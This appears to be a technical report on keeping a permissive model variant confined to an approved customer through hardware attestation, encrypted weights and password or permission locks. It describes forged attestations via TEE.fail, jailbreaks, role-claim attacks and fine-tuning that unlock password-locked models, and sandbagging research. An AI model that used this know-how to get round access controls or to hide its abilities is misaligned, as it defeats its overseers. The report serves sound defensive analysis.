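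Rezabek and colleagues propose adding the missing evidence through a second chain of trust that starts with the data center's owner instead of the chip's manufacturer. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records and signs hashes of the software a machine starts with. In their design, the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own servers. Some measurements of the confidential virtual machine then appear in both Intel's report and the TPM's, and the verifier checks that they agree. This is meant to stop an operator from combining a genuine report from a cloud server with a model running somewhere else. The researchers built a version on Intel servers in Google Cloud. AMD's current chips can't support the design because they don't measure what loads after launch.

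The design assumes that the cloud company is honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That seems reasonable for a machine the power company rents from Google. If the machine is in the power company's own building, though, the second signature would come from the power company, which is the party the provider is trying to check.

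Another approach estimates a machine's position from the time that signals take to reach it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented GPUs and measured the round trip between each machine and computers at known positions. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, c, so a round trip of t seconds means that the machine is no farther away than

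r = ½ × t × ⅔ × c.

The fastest round trip to a rented B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of one measuring computer. Combining 168 of the 169 readings (one was faulty) placed it within 44 km of the data center the seller had named. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations tested. Precision depends on having measuring computers nearby. In an earlier test with fewer of them, the method couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia.

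A dishonest operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal arrive faster than physics allows. A quick reply shows that some machine is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show where the machine is. The operator could still keep the real machine elsewhere and have a nearby one answer for it. To prevent this, Alpay and Alpay combine the location check with a fingerprint of the GPU, based on tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. The fingerprint distinguished two GPUs without error, but these were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for distinguishing two GPUs of the same model, which an operator would be more likely to swap. They also say the method is not tamper-proof, since an operator can refuse to run it. Locating a machine to within a 44 km radius doesn't show which building it is in or who can enter the room.

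### Whether attestation confines a model to its approved setting

A provider might reason that a valid attestation means its permissive variant runs only in the approved setting. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The keys that sign attestations stay secret.
2. The measured software does what its makers claim.
3. Nobody who controls the machine has useful physical access to it.

Even if all three hold, an attestation describes one machine. It can't rule out a second copy of the weights elsewhere, so the provider must also make sure that no usable copy leaves the protected environment.

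Attestation's claim about which software a server runs is hard to check from outside. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer aims to guarantee the behavior of a correctly constructed program. A matching hash identifies a program without showing that it is correct. If the provider's serving program had a flaw that exposed the weights, every server running it would still pass attestation.

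Much of the other software in the chain is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, calls the mode proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. An earlier version of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), found that only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source. The researchers had to offer informed speculation about the parts they could not reach by experiment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google signs the measurements of its finished firmware file, so a customer can confirm that it is the file Google intended, but Google doesn't publish the source code. This doesn't show that the software is unsafe, but the provider has to trust the manufacturers and cloud companies about much of it.

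The premises about keys and physical access are closely connected. Intel and AMD encrypt memory, which protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later, but both companies' threat models explicitly exclude tampering with the hardware while it is running. If such an attack exposes a signing key, the damage extends well beyond the machine the attacker opened.

### TEE.fail

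On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack of this kind on current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Earlier research estimated that the necessary equipment would cost around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could carry out the attack for less than $1,000 with secondhand parts. The author at Ritual estimates that it takes about 15 minutes.

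The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust rating. With it they could forge attestations for any computer, including one with no protection. They also defeated NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking the GPU itself. That mode relies on the main processor's confidential virtual machine, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes, and the researchers could now fake that virtual machine. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running GPU workloads without protection. The applications they attacked this way included an interface for a language model. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted secret keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

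For a permissive variant, the forged attestations matter most. Without touching the power company's server, an attacker could extract a key from their own Intel server and use it to make an unprotected computer look like an approved one. If the provider's policy accepted any genuine Intel chip with the right software, the provider would then send the weights to that computer, where the attacker could copy them. The attacker would also need a stolen credential or an accomplice to pass the separate check of the customer's account.

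Both manufacturers replied on the day of the disclosure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues criticize how others use the technology rather than accusing the companies of breaking a promise. Their complaint is that the chips' designers rely on the data center's operator for physical security, while many applications use the chips precisely to avoid trusting an operator. The property attestation of Chantasantitam and colleagues has the same gap because it also excludes physical attacks and depends on the same Intel signatures.

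The risk from this attack therefore depends on where the machine is. At a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, attach it to a running server and leave unnoticed. The author at Ritual thinks this would be hard to do without leaving traces. In the power company's building, an employee with access to the server room might need only the equipment and some time alone with the server.

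Keys can also leak without anyone opening a machine. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack allows an attacker to forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

### What has changed since

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in its current processors, so the weakness behind the attack cannot be repaired in them. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They recommend that verifiers check a machine's location, or accept only individual processors that they know to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects that relied on attestation have adopted such measures. According to the author at Ritual, every network that published a response either already had extra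 controls on who could join or added them.

A group of these projects supports a registry, also called Proof of Cloud, in which people vouch that particular hardware is under a particular company's control. At the time of the Ritual analysis, only this human verification was working. People have to repeat it for each processor, so it would be slow for a cloud with many thousands of them, but not for a provider with a few customers like the power company.

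Intel is working on a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsements. Intel's attestations already include an identifier for the individual machine. A cloud company or other owner would sign a statement linking this identifier to its name, and the verifier would look for a match. Three Intel engineers, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), set out the format in a July draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. They acknowledge that attestation alone can't show whether the cloud company that claims to host a workload operates the machine.

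Endorsements would make forgery much less useful to outsiders, because a key taken from an attacker's own server would come with an identifier that no cloud company had endorsed. Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it, and that there is no built-in way to cancel a single one before it expires. They recommend short validity periods, but Intel's tool for generating endorsements defaults to five years. Resetting a machine gives it a new identifier, which makes its old endorsements useless, but somebody has to know that a reset is needed.

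The scheme is also unfinished. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version of that tool that could extract identifiers but not yet produce signed endorsements. The author at Ritual knew of no equivalent for AMD.

The endorsement for the power company's server would name the company as the owner, so the provider could reject forged attestations from strangers' machines. The company's own staff would still have the physical access that TEE.fail requires, and a key extracted from that server would carry an endorsed identifier. If the provider doesn't trust the staff with that access, it can keep the variant in a data center run by someone else, but then the company can't use the variant on systems kept off the internet.

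## Encrypted weights and control of the decryption key

If the provider accepts the risk from staff in the server room and puts the permissive variant on the power company's own server, it can ship the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after the server passes attestation. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, a detailed design for others to follow, for delivering proprietary models this way. The design aims to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data. Using a model over the internet protects only the weights, because customers have to send their data to the developer, while running an open-weight model on their own machines protects only the data.

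The approach is already in commercial use. An engineer at the speech company ElevenLabs says it lets governments, hospitals and banks run the company's models on their own servers. Fortanix, which quotes the engineer, makes the software that handles the keys in one version of NVIDIA's design.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

If weights are encrypted in storage and in transit, someone who steals a disk, copies a backup or intercepts a download gets a file that is useless without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server an administrator could then copy them from memory.

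Encryption in use is meant to prevent that theft by using trusted execution environments in the main processor and the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can arrive with the software or separately, and they become readable only inside protected memory. The software removes any temporary readable files when it shuts down.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design should stop anyone with privileged access to the host machine, its storage or its network from seeing the weights through normal controls. The design does not protect against flaws in the program that serves the model, a compromised administrator of the key service, or physical attack. A power company employee with the equipment for the TEE.fail attack would therefore remain a threat.

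The protection also depends on the generation of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the H100 encrypts data traveling between it and the main processor but does not encrypt its own memory. Direct links between H100s are also unprotected, so confidential traffic between them must take a slower route through the main processor. According to the same paper, NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both the memory and the direct links.

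*CloakLM* (2026) argues that weights in GPU memory remain exposed even when the links are encrypted, because serving software stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. It proposes scattering the weights across memory so that someone who copied the memory would have trouble reassembling the model.

### How the provider releases the key

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider first builds and signs an image, which is a complete copy of the software that the confidential virtual machine will run. It then encrypts the weights and writes a policy for releasing the key. For the power company, the policy might name one version of the image, certain firmware versions and one type of GPU, and would require confidential mode on every GPU in the server.

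The company's administrators install the encrypted files and start the machine, but they never hold the key. Once a verifier has accepted the machine's attestation, a second program, the key broker, confirms the requester's identity and sends the key over an encrypted connection. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins accepting requests.

That connection must end inside the machine that passed the check. Otherwise an attacker could have an approved machine pass attestation and collect the key on a different one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a way to prevent this for an encrypted adapter. The protected machine keeps the private key for the connection in its own memory and ties the matching public key to its attestation report. The adapter's owner releases the decryption key only if four conditions hold together:

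release = valid signatures ∧ approved platform ∧ approved application ∧ matching session,

where ∧ means "and". The last condition covers the connection's public key, the nonce and the identity of the session.

The provider also has to decide where the key service will run. In NVIDIA's sequence, the provider loads the key and the policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. This would suit a power company that keeps its systems off the internet, but the provider would have to trust whoever administers that system. If the provider runs the service itself, it keeps control of the key, but the company's server needs a connection to the provider whenever it starts, so an outage would stop the model from starting.

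Developers have begun to standardize these policies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for stating the release conditions alongside the model. The security company OPAQUE developed the format. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. The demonstration could therefore show how the rules work, but not how well they hold up on actual hardware.

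### Moving the server or changing its software

If someone unplugs the power company's server and sets it up elsewhere, the server loses the decrypted weights from its memory and has to request the key again. The request would probably succeed. NVIDIA's verifier rejects outdated evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and unapproved GPU settings, but moving the server causes none of these problems. To prevent this, the provider would have to add a check of the server's location or network address, or use a key service that the server can reach only from the original building.

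Copying the encrypted files to another computer is less useful to a thief, because that computer would have to pass the same checks. This protection fails if the thief can forge an attestation, and TEE.fail demonstrated such a forgery.

Changes to the software are easier to catch. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells installers to start the machine with an altered disk image, different firmware or a different number of virtual processors, and to confirm that it receives no key. The machine should also receive no key if a GPU is not in confidential mode.

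Legitimate updates also change the measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires operators to record the new measurements and have the policy change approved. If the power company installed an urgent security patch before the provider had approved it, its testers could lose access to the model at the next restart.

Someone could also interfere after the key has arrived. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard attestation of confidential virtual machines covers only measurements made at startup, so it misses later changes. For example, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an administrator of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, can open a command line inside an attested confidential virtual machine and read its data.

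One solution releases the key to the application instead of the whole machine. A component in the machine's operating system measures the application, and the key service checks that measurement separately before it sends the key. This design also disables the functions an administrator could use to copy the application's memory. In NVIDIA's simpler approach, the provider leaves interactive administration out of the image.

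### Withdrawing permission

If the provider ends the power company's permission, it can disable the key at once, but under NVIDIA's design this takes effect only when the server next tries to start and fails to decrypt the model. NVIDIA's emergency procedure likewise stops the release of keys. A server that is already running has the key and the decrypted weights in memory, and the power company controls when it restarts, so the company's testers might be able to use the model for weeks after permission ends.

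The provider cannot recall a key that it has released. Changing the key protects new copies of the weights, but anyone who saved the old key and the old encrypted file can still open that file. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* notes that the company's service can release only keys that their owner has marked as exportable. Once a key leaves the service, the provider depends on the approved software to keep it secret and to erase it when told.

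Permissions that expire quickly reduce the problem. The adapter design gives each session a limited lifetime and numbers its requests in increasing order. The provider could similarly write its serving program to erase the key after 24 hours unless it receives a signed renewal. If the power company removed that rule, the program's measurement would change and the program would fail its next attestation. The program would have to stop when no renewal arrived, since the company could otherwise keep the model running by disconnecting the network. It would also need a clock that the company could not set back.

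The checks take little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 seconds to attest an Intel machine and its GPU together, although they ran the verifier on the same server and had to skip some checks because their processor was a pre-production version. Reloading the weights takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a Blackwell B200 GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, depending on the test, against about 52 normally. At those confidential-mode speeds, loading 400 gigabytes of weights over a single link would take between 40 seconds and two minutes, so a daily restart would be a minor inconvenience for the testers.

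### Measured costs

Four groups have measured how much confidential mode slows a running language model. They report throughput, the number of tokens (word fragments) produced per second. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used one from Google. Schambach and colleagues tested an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s.

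| Study and hardware | Model | Load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, one H100 | Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues, one H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Batches of 64 down to 1 | 35–63%, as reported |
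| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, long answers | About 3% |

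The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate by dividing the difference in speed by the slower speed of the confidential setup. The table divides the difference by the normal speed instead.

Most of the variation on a single GPU seems to come from software. While a GPU works on one token, ordinary serving software copies the previous one back to the main processor. On the B200, confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate process, and the loss almost disappeared. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and have an interest in reporting small losses, but they also published the large ones. In June 2026 this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a customer who installed one unchanged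 could lose a third of the server's capacity.

With several GPUs, the performance loss comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them, which software cannot avoid. The loss is greatest for short answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and a few percent when they were 2,048 tokens long. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model tested, lost 11% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 2% with inputs of 32,000.

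Confidential mode can also reduce a server's capacity under heavy use. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 30-billion-weight model reached its maximum speed at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode but kept getting faster up to 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar servers. Twelve testers would rarely create that much traffic. At one to eight simultaneous requests, the modified software on eight B200s showed no measurable loss, while the H200 system performed worst when handling one request at a time. A small team would therefore need well-configured software more than a larger server.

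### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, the provider could keep the key permanently by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The power company's server could run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, and the provider would decrypt only the answer.

Homomorphic encryption is far too slow in practice. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day. They cite systems that need minutes to recognize a single handwritten digit, a task that tiny models do almost instantly. Homomorphic encryption also does not detect tampering with the calculation. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate together without revealing their inputs to each other, has similar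 practical problems. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that trusted hardware is currently the only workable protection for running large language models.

### Protecting part of a model

Many customers' machines lack a GPU with a confidential mode, including those that use NVIDIA's popular A100. A small model can run entirely on a protected main processor, and Chrapek and colleagues measured performance losses of under 10% for Llama2 models that fit on one Intel processor. The 70-billion-weight version needed two processors and took longer than 200 milliseconds per word, about the time a person takes to read one.

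Other designs run only part of the model in protected hardware and the rest on an ordinary GPU. Slalom, an early example that Chrapek and colleagues discuss, runs a model's linear layers, which consist mostly of large multiplications, on the GPU. This makes better use of the GPU, but Chrapek and colleagues consider such designs less secure than those that protect the whole model.

*Amulet* (2025) instead gives the GPU a scrambled copy of the model. The customer's device downloads the encrypted weights, and its protected processor receives the key after attestation. The processor decrypts and scrambles the weights before passing them to the GPU, and it also disguises each request. The customer does not need a special GPU, but an attacker can copy the scrambled weights and study them indefinitely, so security depends on the scrambling as well as on the protected processor.

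*Tessera* (2026) proposes new hardware for small devices, with a decryption unit between the memory and the AI processor. The developer encrypts each model's key for one chip and one approved application, so copied files would not work on another device. The device can presumably keep using the key without contacting the developer again, which would make permission hard to withdraw.

A provider that made its permissive variant with a small adapter could encrypt only the adapter, as the design for private LoRA adapters does. Even if the rest of the model is no more dangerous than the public version, a thief who got those unprotected weights could cheaply fine-tune them to remove the refusals. This design makes more sense when the main model is already public, or when the adapter contains knowledge that the main model lacks.

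### Answers and copied abilities

Encryption protects the weight files, but it doesn't control what authorized users do with the model. A tester at the power company could ask the model for a working exploit and then send it to a friend. The server would still pass attestation, and the weights would still be secret.

The provider is also less likely to notice misuse, because in NVIDIA's design it does not see requests or answers, and the customer decides what the system logs. This privacy is one of the design's selling points, but it removes the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on to catch dishonest users. The provider could build classifiers and usage limits into the approved image, and the customer could not remove them without failing attestation. But the provider would need the customer's agreement and a network connection to receive reports of misuse. The power company would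 have reason to object to both, since the model's answers could describe weaknesses in the company's control systems.

A dishonest customer can copy some of the model's abilities without accessing the weights, through distillation: collecting the model's answers to many questions and training a second model to imitate them. The second model has its own weights, so the provider's key and expiry date have no effect on it. A customer approved for offensive security work would be well placed to do this, because the permissive variant answers the requests that the public version refuses.

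Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude Fable 5 to detect distillation. On its own servers, Anthropic can also compare traffic across accounts, which a classifier isolated in the power company's building could not do.

*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would place stricter controls on information such as logits, the numerical scores a model gives to each possible next token. Logits reveal more about a model than its finished text does, so withholding them should make copying harder. But the stricter controls are not aimed at ordinary answers, which the testers need to do their jobs. A daily limit on requests would slow copying, though twelve people using the model normally for a year would still collect a large set of examples.

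## Passwords and permission labels in the prompt

Encryption and attestation control where a model can run, but they don't change how it responds to requests. A developer can also train a model so that its permissive behavior depends on the text of the prompt. The provider could then use one set of weights for everyone. When one of the power company's testers logged in, the server would add a secret string to the system prompt, and the model would answer requests for exploits. Other customers' prompts would lack the string, so the model would refuse their requests for exploits.

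### Password-locked models

A password-locked model shows some capability only when a particular string is in the prompt, and imitates a weaker model otherwise. To build such models, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, collected answers to the same kinds of questions from a strong model and a weak one. They then fine-tuned a capable model on both sets, with this rule for the answer it should learn:

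target answer = the strong model's answer if the prompt contains the password, and the weak model's answer otherwise.

The usual password was an ordinary English sentence about reading the problem carefully. Of the questions paired with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond to the right one rather than to any extra sentence.

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to test evaluators, not to control access. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing what it can do, and those tests mislead them if the model sandbags, or performs below its real ability. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. Few natural examples were known, so they made artificial ones in which they could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the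 nonprofit Redwood Research, had proposed the idea, partly to learn how well a company could hide what its models can do.

### Restoring the locked abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then tried to restore each ability by fine-tuning without the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Poor demonstrations worked less well. After fine-tuning on examples from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password.

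Unlocking one subject tended to unlock others. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored the model's ability in the rest, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, examples of one restored the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although on MMLU the size of the effect varied by subject. If the provider used one password for hacking and another for virology, someone who could fine-tune the model on hacking might therefore regain some of its ability in virology.

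Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones, was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In the earlier Redwood experiments, reinforcement learning barely improved four small models whose developer had locked their ability to add seven to ten numbers.

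A lock can be somewhat stronger if a model learns it during its original training rather than through fine-tuning. In a toy task with models of 18 million weights, unlocking those that learned it during original training took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. This limits how far the 2024 results apply to sandbagging in general. It is also a problem for access control, because a provider that relied on a password would be building the kind of model that may be easier to unlock.

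However, fine-tuning does not always work so well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought two password-locked Mistral models to only 18–39% accuracy, depending on the model and method, with large differences between runs. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, brought the same models to 51–58%. Someone without access to the weights could therefore recover more of these models' capability than someone who fine-tuned them.

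### A secret key for restricted knowledge

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, used a password to control access. Their key is a string of 10 random tokens that authorized users put in the system prompt. They trained the model on pairs of responses to each restricted question, one detailed and one a refusal. Training favored the detailed response when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent. Like Roland and colleagues, they wanted to avoid training a separate model for each group of users.

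The researchers tested it on two kinds of knowledge, using three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The first was medicine, using about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum. The second was a set of facts about 20 fictional authors, which the researchers first had to teach the models.

Authorized users lost little performance. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 out of 100 on the medical questions, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same material without a lock. Its MMLU score fell from 65.2% before this training to 63.9% afterward.

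The lock on medical knowledge was nearly perfect, but the lock on the invented authors was less reliable. The published scores are consistent with a test of 4,400 questions about authors, 400 of which the model should have refused. If so, the Llama 3 version answered about 43 of those 400 without the key, the smaller Llama 2 version about 69, and the larger Llama 2 version about 5. It may be easier for a model to learn to restrict a whole field than to restrict particular facts that resemble unrestricted ones.

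The only attack Liu and colleagues report is guessing the key. They tried 10 wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. Blind guessing is almost certain to fail because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different keys of 10 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that only an exact match works, but they drew their wrong keys at random, so their test gives little evidence about keys that are nearly right. In related work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger phrase sets off, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger could also produce the behavior.

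The researchers acknowledge that a leaked key would give away the restricted knowledge. The key is also fixed, so changing it presumably means retraining the model. It unlocks either all of the restricted knowledge or none of it, so it could not give the power company's testers help with exploits while withholding virology.

### Permission labels instead of a key

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, allow for many kinds of permission. The server puts labels in the system prompt that state what the user may access, such as cybersecurity or biology. Before answering, the model writes out which permission the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. It should answer only if

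required labels ⊆ user's labels,

which means that the user has every label the request needs. The researchers fine-tuned models on requests with the right labels, with the wrong ones, and with only a "public" label that grants nothing. The testers could have the cybersecurity label without the biology one, and the provider could change a user's labels without retraining the model.

Li and colleagues restricted access to WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and computer security that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also restricted MMLU questions by subject, using its 57 subjects, and passages by source document, and they limited the tools a phone assistant could use. They tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

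On WMDP, accuracy for authorized users was within about two percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. On MMLU it was 3 to 10 points lower, perhaps because the model has to distinguish between 57 subjects before it can answer.

The attacks on WMDP included handwritten jailbreaks, persuasive messages written by another AI, and an automated method that revises its prompts. For users with the wrong label, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Users with only the public label did no better against the two larger models. Against the smallest model, they succeeded 6.5% of the time without any attack and up to 9% of the time with one.

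Li and colleagues also report that SudoLM failed badly in their comparison, often answering users who had the wrong label. But they describe their version of SudoLM as relying on permission labels in the system prompt rather than a secret key, so the result is weak evidence about how well a secret key works.

The written decision seems to control the answer. When the researchers inserted a false statement that an authorized user lacked permission, the model went from never refusing to always refusing. A mistake in the labels would therefore lead to a mistaken answer, and the model has no independent way to know who the user is.

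### Permission control inside the model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid retraining by working with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They noticed that the same question produces recognizably different activations when the prompt assigns the user a different role. For each role, they average the activations from sample questions to get a reference point. When a user sends a request, the system measures how far the model's activations lie from the reference point for that user's role:

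risk = Σ wₗ × dₗ,

where dₗ is the distance at layer l of the model and wₗ is the weight given to that layer. If the risk is low, the model answers normally. If it is high, the system refuses. In between, the system shifts the activations toward the user's own role and away from the others, so that the model can still give a partial answer.

The test imitated a company with five departments: human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. It used 11,000 invented questions, each with a different suitable answer for each department, and three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The method cut the measured rate of restricted terms in answers from 2.5–4.7% to under 1%. Another AI judged the answers at least as fluent, and at least as close to the approved answers, as those from a model with written rules. However, Google's Gemma model satisfied 75% of legitimate requests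 with the method, compared with 81% with written rules. Answers took 10–25% longer than without any access control.

All of this concerns single questions about office information. Zhang and colleagues note that a user could gather restricted information over several turns, which their method doesn't track. Help with an exploit usually takes many turns, so the provider would first need a way to track requests across turns.

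### Secrets and claims

A password works because outsiders don't know it, but anyone can type a claim of authority such as "I work in the legal department". Permission labels aren't secret either, and an attacker could easily guess that one is called "cybersecurity". They are more reliable than a claim only because the server writes them in the system prompt after checking the user's login. The model then has to act on a label in the system prompt but ignore the same words in a user's message.

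Models do not make this distinction reliably by default. Zhang and colleagues tested how often users could get restricted information by pretending to have another role:

| Model | No access rules | Rules in the system prompt | Activation-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 28% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 89% | 31% | 8% |

Written rules helped a lot, and the activation method helped further. But a 10% success rate is still high when an attacker can retry. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about 65% of the time. Chain-of-Authorization did better against appeals to authority and expertise, though it was tested on different questions. Those attacks succeeded less than 0.3% of the time for users with the wrong label. These are small models, but Claude Mythos 5.1 also accepts some unverifiable claims of authorization.

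A secret key that only the server can insert avoids much of this difficulty. The server can check the login, add the key itself and never show it to the user. It can also reject any user message that contains the key, so a leaked copy would not work through the normal service. If users type the key themselves, as they could with SudoLM, the server can't distinguish an authorized user from someone who got the key from a friend.

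### Whether a secret is enough behind an API

A provider might argue that a secret in the prompt is enough as long as the model is available only through an API, the interface that customers' programs send requests to. Outsiders can't see the system prompt or the weights and can't guess ten random tokens, so only the server could turn on the permissive behavior.

An attacker who can only send prompts doesn't need the password, because the model still has the locked ability and another prompt may bring it out. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to refuse requests on subjects such as mathematics and database queries unless given a password. Simple jailbreaks failed, but stronger ones got past the locks between 12% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, the subject and the attack. The most successful attack worked at least 68% of the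 time in every case.

Those figures probably overstate the danger. The researchers counted any response without typical refusal words as a success, even if the answer was wrong. They also assumed that their strongest attacker could develop prompts on a local copy of the target model, which outsiders should not have. Still, the Mistral models recovered much of their ability from five examples in the prompt, which suggests that a lock can fail against much simpler methods.

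Using several passwords creates further problems. After He and colleagues locked both mathematics and database queries on one model, it still solved 35% of the mathematics problems, down from 40%. They propose replacing passwords with adapters that the server attaches based on the user's login.

A secret that the server inserts into the prompt doesn't protect against a stolen login, because the server will insert it for the thief too. The group that used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials would have gotten past this protection without knowing it existed. The provider could at least cancel the login. A password that users type is worse, since one tester could share it with any number of people and the provider could not change it without retraining the model.

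Fine-tuning through a provider's service is a more serious threat. He et al. exclude it from their setting, but some providers sell it, and it is the method that worked so well in 2024. Providers could screen out examples about hacking, but training on examples from one locked subject can restore another, so harmless examples might be enough to restore hacking ability. A provider that relies on a password would do better not to offer fine-tuning on the locked model.

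Once someone has a copy of the weights, a password offers very little protection. The thief can fine-tune the model or change its activations while it runs. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94–101% of the locked performance on multiple-choice questions by changing activations in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They needed no retraining and as few as two to five pairs of examples. However, they took their reference measurements with the password present, so the result doesn't show that a thief without it would do equally well. The method also failed on a model whose developers had added circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts the model's internal processing of restricted requests. According to He and colleagues, earlier models that combined passwords with circuit breaking withstood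 hostile prompts but became worse at other tasks.

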